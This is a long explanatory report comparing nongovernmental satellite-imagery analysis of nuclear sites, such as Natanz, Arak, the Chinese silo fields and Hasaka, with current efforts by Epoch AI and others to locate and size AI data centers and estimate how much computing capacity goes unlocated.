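# Nongovernmental satellite analysis of nuclear programs as a model for monitoring AI

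## Who analyzes nuclear sites from space, and what the images show

Nongovernmental analysts at think tanks, universities, nonprofits and news organizations buy or download images of countries' nuclear sites from commercial satellite companies. They use the images to work out what the sites are for, how large they are and whether they are running. They have no classified data or government access. They started in earnest around 2000, when sharp images first went on public sale, and have since studied sites in Iran, North Korea, Syria, Pakistan, China and elsewhere. More recently, a few groups have used similar methods to study AI data centers, which house chips specialized for training or running AI models.

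Nongovernmental analysts have studied nuclear sites long enough to have a track record. In some cases, inspectors later entered the building or took samples, or the operator disclosed what it was. This direct evidence, called ground truth, has shown that some findings were right and others were wrong. Other findings stayed in dispute for years. The main reason to study the nuclear cases first is that there has been far less time to check the findings of analysts who study AI data centers.

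### How the images came onto the market

Governments began photographing nuclear sites from orbit in the early 1960s. The public got images from Landsat, a US civilian satellite launched in 1972, but objects much smaller than 80 meters across did not stand out in them. *Commercial Satellite Imagery and National Security* (Richelson 2012) attributes the early limits to security concerns, which led the US government at first to restrict civilian satellites to a resolution of 33 feet (about 10 meters) or worse, meaning that each pixel covered at least that width of ground. The French satellite SPOT-1 reached 10 meters in 1986, and its images were sold commercially.

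Images with a resolution of ten meters were of some use. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, a survey for the European Commission, recalls that by the late 1990s researchers had used the images then on sale to correctly locate a reactor in Algeria and the nuclear test sites of India and Pakistan, though they knew where to look from other public information. Recognizing a plant from its buildings takes a sharper image. Hui Zhang, a Princeton researcher whose work Pabian cites, studied declassified spy photographs with a resolution of roughly 1.8 meters and showed that they were good enough to identify the major kinds of nuclear plant and to monitor whether the plants were operating.

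Commercial images passed that mark with the Ikonos satellite. A 1992 US law had let companies apply for licenses to fly high-resolution satellites, and a 1994 directive from President Clinton opened the way to selling the images abroad. According to Earth Imaging Journal's *Earth Observation Comes of Age* (2014), in the first launches one company lost two satellites and its competitor, Space Imaging, lost the first Ikonos. Space Imaging put a replacement into orbit in September 1999, with a resolution of about 80 centimeters.

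In early 2000, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite with optical resolution better than two meters. Pabian counted nearly 30 satellites or systems at two meters or better in 2015, the sharpest at 31 centimeters, which is fine enough to tell a sedan from a station wagon. Moric (2022), in *Capabilities of Commercial Satellite Earth Observation Systems and Applications for Nuclear Verification*, counted 300 in September 2021, but used a looser cutoff of five meters and included radar satellites, so the two totals are not comparable. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, reports that several companies can now deliver a resolution of 25 centimeters or better. Prices fell from $3,000 or more for an archived frame in the early years to as little as $350 for 25 square kilometers by 2015, and Google Earth has offered many older images online for free since 2005.

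Frequency matters as much as sharpness, because a single picture of a finished building shows little about how it was built. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, commercial satellites took pictures days apart, at resolutions of 10 to 30 meters. At Fukushima in 2011, one company's satellites photographed the plant at about 50 centimeters one minute before a reactor building exploded and again three minutes after. The timing was lucky, but more satellites make such timing more likely. By 2015, the US company Planet Labs had launched 101 shoebox-sized satellites, aiming to image the whole Earth every day at about three meters. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites supply frequent free images at ten meters. Images from both systems are too coarse to show a cooling unit clearly, but they will show the week in which somebody cleared a field and started to build. An analyst can then buy one sharp image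 of the right place.

Unlike optical cameras, radar satellites don't need daylight or a clear sky. They send out pulses, record the echoes as they move along their orbit, and combine them into an image. Korda explains that if a satellite repeats the same flight path on two dates, software can compare the two radar images and detect tiny changes in the ground. This can show that heavy vehicles have disturbed a dirt road, where an optical image shows only the road.

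Until recently, thermal sensors, which record heat, had very coarse resolution, around 100 meters for Landsat. A Korean satellite launched in 2015 improved that to 5.5 meters. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, reaches 3.5 meters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At that resolution, the heat of individual buildings at a data center should be visible, though the report leaves testing this to future research.

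### The groups that watch nuclear sites

The Institute for Science and International Security (hereafter the Institute), a Washington think tank founded by David Albright, has probably been publishing nuclear imagery work for longer than any other group. The Institute's own account, in *Commercial Satellite Imagery Analysis for Countering Nuclear Proliferation* (Albright, Burkhard and Lach, 2018), lists North Korea, Iran, India, Pakistan and Israel among the countries the Institute watches, and credits groups like the Institute with changing government policies.

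Two Washington groups concentrate on North Korea. 38 North, a program of the Stimson Center, publishes regular reports on Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, publishes analyses of satellite images of North Korean sites.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, founded in 1989 in Monterey, California, employs and trains analysts. Its parent school, the Middlebury Institute, is closing its degree programs by the summer of 2027, but Middlebury says the center will continue.

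The Federation of American Scientists is best known for counting nuclear weapons, mostly from budgets, treaty data and other documents, but also from images. Korda, who works there, recounts the best-known case in which one of its estimates was checked against an official figure, a direct test that few outside nuclear estimates have had. In 2010, Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris were about to publish an estimate of 5,100 warheads in the US stockpile when the government declassified the actual number, 5,113.

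Open Nuclear Network, based in Vienna, uses public sources to study nuclear risks. Its *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification*, supported by the British foreign ministry, covers developments at selected nuclear test sites from July 2023 to March 2024. GlobalSecurity.org, which John Pike founded in 2000 after years at the Federation of American Scientists, keeps a large online reference on military and nuclear sites.

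Unlike the outside analysts, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can send people into nuclear sites. This UN-linked body inspects declared sites and can ask to visit others, to make sure that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It set up its own satellite imagery unit in 2001 and buys many of the same commercial images as they do, which it uses to plan inspections and look for undeclared activity. Much of what has been confirmed on the ground about nuclear programs comes from IAEA inspectors, and AI data centers have no equivalent agency.

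### Two routes to bomb material

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both start with mined uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to around 90 percent for a typical weapon. Enrichment plants usually use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant links thousands of them into groups called cascades.

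Plutonium is made in a reactor, where some of the heavier uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Workers then dissolve the used fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. This route takes many facilities, which makes it hard to hide. Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) lists a mine, a mill, a purification plant, a fuel factory, a reactor that runs on heavy water or graphite, a plant to make the heavy water or graphite, and a reprocessing plant.

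Analysts look for signatures, which are visible features, or sets of features, that indicate what a site is used for. The plutonium route has strong signatures because a reactor must get rid of a great deal of heat, either through cooling towers, which give off plumes of vapor, or by discharging warm water into a river. (The size of a plutonium-producing reactor is usually given as its heat output, in megawatts of heat or MWt, because a reactor that produces more heat also makes more plutonium.) 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) cites full water discharge from the small reactor there as the evidence that it had restarted after about three months. The analysts also watched the chimney of the steam plant that serves the nearby reprocessing plant. They saw occasional smoke, judged it too irregular for a reprocessing campaign, and concluded that none was under way.

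Centrifuge plants are much harder to detect. They use modest amounts of power, give off modest heat and fit inside a plain industrial building or underground. Lewis's *Commercial Satellite Imagery* says that an underground centrifuge plant on flat land should show a very large pit during construction, then ventilation structures and an electrical substation. The pit is the best of these clues, but it is visible only until the builders cover the roof with earth, so analysts need an image taken before then.

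The enrichment plant at Yongbyon shows how small the remaining clues can be. In September 2014 a coarse Landsat thermal image showed a warm spot at one corner of the plant. Pabian describes how analysts then went back to sharper optical images of that corner and found two banks of three small cooling units, one bank for each centrifuge hall. An image from January 2014 showed white patches beside both banks, probably vapor that had frozen on the ground, which suggested that both were already running. But the analysts already knew what the building was, because the American scientist Siegfried Hecker had visited the first hall in 2010 and seen the centrifuges. They could not have identified an unknown factory as an enrichment plant from six cooling units alone.

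### An AI data center from above

An AI data center takes in electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat, so from orbit it has more in common with a reactor than with a centrifuge hall. The main buildings, or data halls, are very large, with flat and usually pale roofs, and on their own they could pass for warehouses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together set them apart:

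- Cooling equipment, which stands on the roof or around the building and looks like rows of rectangular units with fans on top.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which look like a line of plain rectangular boxes along the side of the hall.
- A substation, which in the United States is typically a gray slab covered with boxes and cables. In China it is often inside a building of its own.

The Federation of American Scientists says that identifying such features requires a resolution of about 50 centimeters or finer, and Epoch AI prefers 30 centimeters or finer so that it can count the fans. Some sites also have gas turbines to generate their own power. An October 2019 image of the site of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, would have shown none of this equipment, but an October 2025 image shows three substations, two types of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and 12 turbines.

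 That overstates the contrast a little, since the smallest of the three substations was there before xAI arrived.

Two measures recur in this work. IT power is the electrical power available to a data center's computers, excluding the power used for cooling and other overhead. An H100-equivalent is a unit of AI computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

### What no image shows

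In 1990, researchers considering commercial imagery warned, in Pabian's summary, that "imagery does not come with labels." The most important equipment is under a roof, so satellite images don't show how many centrifuges are in a hall, what type they are or how highly they enrich uranium. They don't show the chips in a finished data center either, although the Federation of American Scientists suggests that images of the bare foundations might reveal how many rows of equipment the builders have planned.

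Satellite images don't show which chips a data center holds, and the chips make a large difference to its computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated in late November 2026 that Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had the most IT power of any known AI data center, at 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946. But Colossus 2 had more computing capacity, with about 1.11 million H100-equivalents against 818,000, which is about 50% more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI could not get that difference by counting cooling fans in the images, so it relies on company statements and estimates of which company owns which chips.

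Satellite images also don't reveal a data center's workload, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Epoch AI often cannot establish which company is renting a site, let alone for what. Intent is the hardest to determine because, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, the same nuclear materials and processes serve civilian and military ends. An analyst who correctly identifies an enrichment plant still does not know whether its owner wants reactor fuel or a bomb.

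### The groups that watch AI data centers

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, runs the main public database of frontier data centers. It launched the database on November 4, 2025, with *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The database then covered 13 sites, all in the United States, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. A year later it covered 96 sites. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated their share of world capacity at 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The range is wide because nobody outside the industry knows the total very well. The analysts combine satellite images with permits and company statements, and they publish their methods.

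SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, covers far more data centers. Its *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than five thousand, using property records, permits, power data and software that analyzes satellite images. The customers are cloud companies, chip suppliers and investors. People who do not pay for the model cannot check it, which limits its use as public evidence, however good it is.

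The Federation of American Scientists worked on nuclear issues before it began studying data centers. Its data center report compares satellite images of a site in the United Arab Emirates with company announcements and identifies the equipment at Colossus. The report's author had labeled images for Epoch AI's database, so agreement between the report and the database is weaker confirmation than it appears.

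Not everyone thinks the approach will go far. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power use are so hard to extract. The Federation's report concedes that no image shows the chips, and defends the method for checking construction and for broad estimates of capacity. Anyone who wants to rely on such an analysis, of a reactor or of a data center, has to ask:

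1. How did the analysts find the site, and how many others did they miss? (A miss is a real site that they did not find or did not recognize.)
2. Is the building what they take it for, or is it a false positive, a site wrongly identified as the thing they were looking for?
3. How much can it produce or compute, and how wide is the error?
4. Is it running, and what will its owner do next?
5. When analysts disagree, what evidence would settle the matter?
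6. Who checked the finding before it came out, and does the wording fit the evidence?
7. Did any government act differently because of it?
8. Who pays for the work, and who could cut off the images?
9. If governments ever agree on limits to AI, which of those limits could outsiders check?

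## Finding a site nobody has announced

Outside analysts almost never find a secret site by searching images of a whole country. Iran covers about 1.65 million square kilometers. At the 2015 price of $350 for 25 square kilometers of archived imagery, covering it once in sharp images would have cost about $23 million, and someone would then have had to examine every image. So analysts start with something that narrows the search, such as a tip from a source or a clue in a text, a video or trade records. Sometimes they already know what the site looks like and search a likely region for it, or they compare images taken at short intervals and notice new digging.

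### The tip about Natanz and Arak

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), its US spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, described two "top secret" nuclear facilities under construction at Natanz and Arak, behind front companies that bought nuclear material and equipment. The group cited sources inside the Iranian government. As Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported the next day, it called Natanz a plant for producing nuclear fuel, with a research lab, and Arak a plant for producing heavy water. (Heavy water is rich in deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and some reactors need it to run on natural uranium.)

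The Institute used the group's rough directions to search the archive of DigitalGlobe, a US satellite company, and found an image of Natanz from September 16, a month after the press conference. It also bought an image of Arak. Albright and Hinderstein (2002) published their analysis of both images on December 12 in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*. They agreed with the group that Arak looked like a heavy water plant under construction, but disagreed about Natanz. They thought it was unlikely to be a factory for finished fuel and said it was possibly an enrichment plant, most likely one with gas centrifuges.

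Inspectors soon settled the point. Albright and Hinderstein (2003), in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, reported that senior IAEA officials visited on February 21, 2003, and saw a pilot plant with about 160 centrifuges and parts for another 1,000. The group's phrase was imprecise but not absurd, because enrichment is one step in making reactor fuel. It is also the step that matters most for making a bomb.

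The images gave the Institute the exact location, the size of the buildings and the state of the work, but Albright and Hinderstein also drew on confidential sources to identify the site. The tip was also very good. The National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), dated December 1, placed Natanz about 40 kilometers southeast of Kashan, across from a named village on the old highway. It described two halls of about 2.5 hectares each, eight meters underground. The Institute measured the two largest underground structures at about 190 by 170 meters each, or 3.2 hectares. A tipster can be wrong about a building's purpose and still be nearly right about its location and size, which is what an analyst with an image archive needs.

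### Who found Natanz first?

The opposition group credited the discovery to its own research, helped by a network inside Iran. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis disagreed in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), relying mainly on a December 23, 2002 report by the journalist Mark Hibbs. Western officials had told Hibbs that US intelligence analysts had suspected both sites for about a year, based on spy satellite images and information about Iran's purchases. About six months before the report, which would be around June 2002, the United States had given the IAEA the precise coordinates, and a few people in Vienna had started examining commercial images of the sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, confirmed the six-month timing to the Associated Press.

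That is decent evidence that the US government knew of Natanz before the press conference. The evidence on where the group got its information is much weaker. Lewis thinks somebody leaked the American findings to the group, while the Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports that Israeli intelligence is widely believed to have supplied the information. Neither account cites a document or a named witness, and the group's own story could also be partly true.

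Much of the quarrel is over what "found" means. US intelligence seems to have known first, and the group told the public first. Arms Control Wonk notes that Corey Hinderstein of the Institute was the first person to say publicly that Natanz was a centrifuge plant, on CNN. If the tip did start in an intelligence service, the most famous find in nongovernmental nuclear monitoring depended on a government with spy satellites, and on that government, or somebody in it, wanting the site to become public. That would be uncomfortable for anyone who wants to copy the method.

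### A video clip and three fields of silos

As far as anyone has said, outside analysts found the Chinese missile silos without a tip. Silos are underground launch tubes for nuclear missiles, so they are weapons sites rather than part of the production chain, but this is the best record of outside analysts finding something by searching a large area.

Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a missile training area of 1,000 square kilometers near Jilantai that nobody had publicly identified. According to his colleague Korda, he saw a military exercise in a short clip on Chinese state television and matched features in the video to satellite images. The federation's *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* describes how the analysts then kept watching the area. They looked for new structures in free European satellite images, which were updated every five days, and then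 examined those structures in sharp commercial images. Searching the whole area with sharp images would have cost too much.

They learned what to look for from the training area. Chinese crews built the silos under shelters, partly to protect against winter cold and sandstorms and partly to hide the details from satellites. By early 2021 many of these shelters were inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter. A dome hides what is underneath, but it is far easier to spot in a desert than a hole six meters wide.

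Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center, found the same shelters near Yumen, in Gansu province, in images from the company Planet. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) counted 120 silos under construction, about three kilometers apart, across some 700 square miles. A high-resolution image covers only about 30 square miles, so covering the field would take more than 20 of them, and nobody would order that many images of empty desert without a reason. Planet's near-daily images covered the whole field, and their three-meter resolution is too coarse to show a silo hatch but fine enough to show a dome.

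The *Washington Post* reported the find on June 30, 2021. On July 26, Korda and Kristensen announced a second field of about 110 silos near Hami, about 236 miles away. A third field, with at least 29 silos, became public on August 12, near Ordos in Inner Mongolia. Bugos and Masterson (2021), in *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, credit it to the China Aerospace Studies Institute, which belongs to the US Air Force, so it is not really a nongovernmental find, though it also relied on satellite imagery. As construction continued, the total for the three fields rose to about 320 silos.

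After the Hami announcement, US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear arsenal, quickly "all but confirmed" the find on Twitter, according to the political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg in Good Authority. On August 12 its commander, Admiral Charles Richard, called China's buildup a "strategic breakout." Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg think the command had probably known about the silos for a long time, and that the outside analysts let it discuss them without exposing how the government knew. China neither confirmed nor denied the finds.

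An American admiral's statement about sites in a Chinese desert probably rests on much better images, but it is not ground truth. The sites themselves provided better evidence. By late 2021, crews had taken down more than 40 of the shelters. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* reported that the structures underneath were consistent with silos, with apparent hatches on raised mounds and wide access roads for trucks. The analysts still wrote "suspected" and "apparent" throughout.

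Searching with a template can miss sites that don't match it and pick up unrelated sites that look similar. The first 11 shelters at Yumen, which went up between March and October 2020, were solid sheds rather than domes. Lewis and Eveleth at first told people that construction began after February 2021, then corrected this when they went back through older images and saw work they had "simply overlooked." The unfamiliar sheds may partly explain the oversight, though they don't say so. Some other Chinese sites looked like silo fields in coarse images because their structures stood in a similar pattern, though much closer together. Sharper images showed that the structures were for wind turbines. The Federation of American Scientists also warned that there might be more silo sites that nobody had spotted.

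### Watching for fresh digging in 2020

In September 2020, after an unexplained explosion at Natanz, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Ali Akbar Salehi, announced that Iran was building a new underground facility. Outside analysts raced to find it. Benito's *How Analysts Uncover Covert Nuclear Facilities with Planet Data* describes how Lewis's team at Middlebury searched daily images of the area around Natanz, at three-meter resolution, for ground that had changed. When they saw signs of construction near the old plant, they ordered a sharp image of that spot.

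Analysts call this "tip and cue," because the cheap, frequent images tip them off and they cue the expensive ones. Planet, which sold both kinds of image, published the account, so it leaves out the searches that found nothing. There is no figure for how many other patches of disturbed earth the team had to rule out.

The search was also fairly easy, because Iran had announced that the facility existed and its old site was a natural place to start looking. In 2002 an analyst without the tip would have had no reason to choose Natanz over any other stretch of central Iran. Change detection can reveal digging, but most digging is for things unrelated to centrifuges, such as mines, waterworks and housing.

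### The sites that analysts missed

Natanz and Arak count as successes for outside analysts, but for a while they were also misses. By the opposition group's account, construction at Arak began in 1996 and at Natanz around 2000. Albright and Hinderstein say that the group was the first to reveal Natanz publicly, so until then no outside analyst had. For these sites and the two silo fields with known starting dates, it is possible to work out how long the builders went unnoticed in public:

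| Site | Construction began | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arak heavy water plant | 1996 | August 2002 | about 6 years |
| Natanz enrichment plant | about 2000 | August 2002 | about 2 years |
| Yumen silo field | March 2020 | June 2021 | 15 months |
| Hami silo field | March 2021 | July 2021 | 4 months |

The delays get shorter, and daily images are surely part of the reason. But nobody could buy a sharp image of Arak until 2000, the analysts who found Hami had just learned from Yumen what to look for, and silo fields are easier to spot because they are enormous. More importantly, the table can only include sites that somebody eventually found.

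Three other nuclear sites became public through governments. In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in Syria that the United States later identified as a reactor, though analysts argued about that for some time. In September 2009, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed Fordow, an enrichment plant inside an Iranian mountain. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker the enrichment hall at Yongbyon.

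An outside analyst may still have published something about these sites beforehand, such as a picture of one of the buildings or an entry in a list of suspicious places, without attracting attention. Confirming that all three sites were missed would require searching what each group published in the years before and finding nothing. They were probably missed, for different reasons. In Syria, an outside analyst had no obvious reason to look at that stretch of desert. The Fordow plant was in tunnels. The hall at Yongbyon was in North Korea's most closely watched nuclear complex, so the difficulty was recognizing it.

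Albright and Hinderstein had warned about something like Fordow six years earlier. In March 2003 they wrote that even if somebody destroyed Natanz, Iran could fairly quickly build a small centrifuge plant that would be "extremely difficult to detect." They estimated that several thousand machines would be enough for a weapons program. They allowed about one square meter of floor per centrifuge, so the machines would fit into a building the size of a large supermarket.

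Finding nothing can also be the correct result. In December 2002, the Institute looked for a reactor that would use Arak's heavy water and could not locate one. Iran planned to build such a reactor but did not start construction until 2004. In 2002, an outside analyst could not have told whether the reactor was well hidden or did not exist yet.

### How Epoch AI finds data centers

Epoch AI's analysts also start with text more often than with images. They read company announcements, news, social media and other people's databases, and they had already compiled a list of large AI chip clusters, which included OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The research firm Aterio had reported another site, the Goodnight data center.

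For example, the *New York Times* alerted the analysts to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, and they read that some were in Madison County, but they had no address. They looked over free and low-cost images of the county until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land, then zoomed in and found buildings that could be data centers. The buildings matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. When a search like this fails, the analysts use AI tools to look for documents such as building permits, and often find a more exact address.

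The silo hunters worked in a similar way. They used a text to narrow the search to a county, used cleared land to narrow it to a site, and identified what they saw by comparing it with a known example from elsewhere. Data center analysts also come across sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI found sites that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft.

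The big difference is that almost none of the data center owners were hiding their projects. An American data center with diesel backup generators normally needs an air quality permit, local governments often put these permits online, and companies often publicize their largest projects. A government building a secret centrifuge plant would not publish such records. Epoch AI's success in the United States is therefore weak evidence of how well its analysts would do against an owner who kept a project out of the news and the permit files. In a country that publishes no permits, they would have to rely much more on images, and searching those images with a template can also fail. Amazon's standard data center, for example, has no obvious cooling fans on the outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

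No public list of AI data centers is complete enough to check which sites a search has missed. The Federation of American Scientists points to several partial lists, which vary in completeness and accuracy. In November 2026, *Over 400 American AI Data Centers Use As Much Electricity As Wisconsin* (Shah 2026) reported on a study of more than 400 very large AI data centers in the United States alone. Epoch AI's newest count is 99 sites worldwide, but its analysts mostly leave out sites that opened before 2024 and give priority to the largest. The study may also have used a broader definition of an AI data center, so the difference between the counts does not mean that Epoch AI failed to find 300 American sites.

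### How much computing nobody has located

Because site lists are so hard to compare, Epoch AI measures its coverage by dividing the total computing capacity of the sites in its database by that of all the AI chips the main manufacturers have delivered. The 15 percent of November 2025 came from 2.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had located, out of roughly 15 million delivered. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a share of 44 percent in September 2026, across 86 sites, not far below the 46 percent (with a range of 30 to 79) of December 3.

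Nobody publishes the total number of chips, so Epoch AI has to estimate that as well. For Nvidia, the largest seller, the analysts proceed as follows:

1. They take the revenue from AI computing that Nvidia reports each quarter.
2. They divide it among chip models, mostly on the basis of what Nvidia tells investors.
3. They divide each model's revenue by an estimated average price, which gives a number of chips.
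4. They convert the chips into H100-equivalents according to how many operations per second each can perform.

Nvidia's own figures provide a partial check on Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8 percent too high for Hopper and 15 percent too low for Blackwell. That is good agreement for an estimate based on revenue, though Epoch AI did not fully explain the gap. Nvidia's chips are also easier to estimate than Google's or Huawei's. For Google's chips, the analysts work from the revenue of Broadcom, the supplier, and for Huawei's they combine other analysts' estimates.

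Estimates of the number of Amazon's chips are the least certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses large data centers with Amazon chips to set a minimum for how many exist, but those are the kind of sites the database is supposed to find. If Amazon had a large site that nobody knew about, its chips could be missing from both the total and the database, and the database's coverage would look better than it was.

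Most of the chip estimates have an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The same uncertainty in the world total would by itself widen the 46 percent estimate to a range of about 31 to 69 percent, which covers most of the published interval. This is only a rough guide, because errors for different manufacturers should partly cancel out and the capacity estimates for individual sites add further error.

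Timing also affects the percentage, because the chip total counts chips that manufacturers have delivered, including some still waiting to be installed. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total grows about 3.3 times a year, or 35 percent a quarter. Epoch AI's analysts generally assume that a chip takes a quarter to go from sale to use. With growth that fast, dividing by chips delivered instead of chips in use noticeably lowers the percentage. Because the total keeps growing, the analysts also have to keep finding sites, or see known ones expand, to keep the percentage from falling.

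The central estimate is that 54 percent of the world's AI computing capacity is at sites outside the database, with a range of 21 to 70 percent. Not all of it is unlocated, because some is in data centers that everyone in the industry knows about and that Epoch AI left out on purpose. Epoch AI puts the IT power of its 99 sites at 15.7 gigawatts. (That newer count includes 1,246 megawatts for Colossus 2, up from 946 in late November, which makes it the largest site by power as well as by computing capacity.) If the rest of the world's chips needed as much power for the same capacity, they would need about 18 gigawatts, with a range of about 4 to 37.

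Eighteen gigawatts is unlikely to be 18 giant sites, because so many would probably have been noticed. It could be 180 sites of 100 megawatts each, or a larger number of smaller ones. Smaller sites attract less news coverage, and Epoch AI warns that those below 100 megawatts may add up to a significant amount. The Federation of American Scientists adds that small and medium data centers may be in existing buildings or in cities, without the rows of equipment that make a large campus easy to recognize.

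A 100-megawatt site is small only by the standards of late 2026. It would hold between 79,000 and 118,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimates of the ratio of computing capacity to power at New Carlisle and Colossus 2. The world's leading data centers had about 100,000 in mid-2024. An outside monitor who covers only the largest sites could therefore miss one as capable as the best of two and a half years earlier.

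### Did nuclear analysts ever have a total?

Outside nuclear analysts have never had a figure quite like the chip total. Iran made its own centrifuges in a network of workshops, rather than buying them from a few listed companies that report revenue every quarter, so nobody outside could add up the output. The closest figure is the size of the US warhead stockpile, which the government declassified in 2010. The Federation of American Scientists' estimate had been off by only 13 warheads. But that was one country's own figure, released voluntarily, and analysts could not use a warhead count to determine whether there was another enrichment plant somewhere.

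Analysts have worked from partial totals. Albright and Hinderstein noticed that Iran was building a heavy water plant at Arak although it had no reactor that needed so much heavy water, and they correctly suspected that one was on the way. A supply without a known user suggests that a user exists or soon will. Epoch AI applies the same reasoning on a much larger scale.

Albright and Hinderstein tried something similar with Natanz. Iran had said that it wanted nuclear power stations with a total capacity of 6,000 megawatts of electricity. Fueling them all would take about 600,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that Natanz could supply up to 250,000 when finished. No known plant would meet the rest of the demand, but this was not evidence of a hidden one, because Iran did not have the power stations yet and planned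 to buy some of its fuel abroad. A government's plan for the next 20 years is a much less reliable total to compare with known sites than a count of chips that customers have already paid for.

Even a good total would not have solved the main problem, which is that a bomb needs only a small fraction of it. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that 10,000 separative work units a year would make enough highly enriched uranium for three weapons. That is 4 percent of what they thought Natanz might produce, and far less than the error in their estimate. Similarly, Colossus 2, the largest AI data center, accounts for roughly 4 percent of the world total, by power, that Epoch AI's figures imply. Subtracting the known sites from the chip total can show that much computing is missing from the list, but the range of 30 to 79 percent is too wide to show whether the missing part includes another site like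 Colossus 2.

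## Deciding what a building is for

An analyst who has found a suspicious building still has to work out what is inside. The analyst usually starts by listing what the suspected plant would need, such as power, ventilation and access for trucks, and checks the images for each item. A missing item counts against the idea. The analyst then asks what else the building could be. Even a striking feature doesn't help to choose between two explanations if it fits both. Finally, the analyst looks for evidence from outside the images, such as a supplier's records or the account of somebody who has been in the building.

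### The spinning factory at Hasaka

In 2006 a Kuwaiti newspaper, citing Western European intelligence agencies, reported that relatives of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had been running secret nuclear work since 2004 at Hasaka, a city in the northeast. According to *Uranium Enrichment Program in Syria?* (Hibbs, 2011), nobody ever confirmed the report.

IAEA investigators wondered about Syria because Israel had bombed the suspected reactor there in 2007, and because they believed that A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, had supplied another government. According to Butler (2011), they studied satellite images intensively and settled on the largest industrial complex in Hasaka.

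The layout reminded them of plans for a centrifuge plant that Khan's network had given Libya. The IAEA had a set of those plans from Libya, and Swiss investigators had seized another. Arms Control Wonk's *AP On Hasaka* (2011) recounts that a former UN investigator told the Associated Press the match was almost exact. Both had a large building with three smaller workshops around it in the same arrangement, and both had covered parking. But as far as Jeffrey Lewis could tell, Libya never built its plant, so there was no finished plant to compare with Hasaka. The plans were also detailed enough to specify where the toilet paper holders went, and only a tiny part of that detail could be checked against a satellite image.

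On November 1, the Associated Press (2011) reported that the complex now appeared to be a cotton-spinning plant and that investigators had found no sign of nuclear production. It still called the resemblance an "unlikely coincidence" and suggested that Syria might have been pursuing uranium as well as plutonium. It also reported that a Syrian official had written to Khan to propose scientific cooperation and a visit to his laboratories.

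Some readers took the claim seriously, including Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a think tank. He wrote the same day of the "discovery" that Syria may have tried to build a centrifuge plant, and put "textile factory" in quotation marks. He sensibly proposed testing the claim by measuring the thickness of the concrete floor. Hibbs was more skeptical. He pointed out that the IAEA had never named Hasaka in its reports to its board, and that nobody had found purchases of equipment for an enrichment plant.

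### Finding the man who built it

Lewis had started on the case a week earlier, after hearing that reporters were asking about the site. In Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory* (2011), he compared ground photographs with overhead images and concluded that the site was most likely the Hasaka Spinning Factory, whose website was full of pictures of textile machines. He did not rule out that Syria had put up the buildings for a nuclear program, then converted them after the 2007 bombing and hastily made the website as cover. The earliest archived copy of the website dated from two months after the bombing. He also thought investigators might simply have been suspicious of every big building in Syria.

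Within days, nobody disputed that the place was a textile factory, but some people thought that Syria had originally meant it for centrifuges. That claim is harder to test, because the machines in a building today don't prove what its builders intended. In Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory Revisited* (2011), Lewis narrowed the matter to whether the date of construction fit the factory's own history and whether the building had features that suggested another purpose. His student Anna Erokhina found articles in Arabic that dated the company to 1976 and its first East German machines to 1983.

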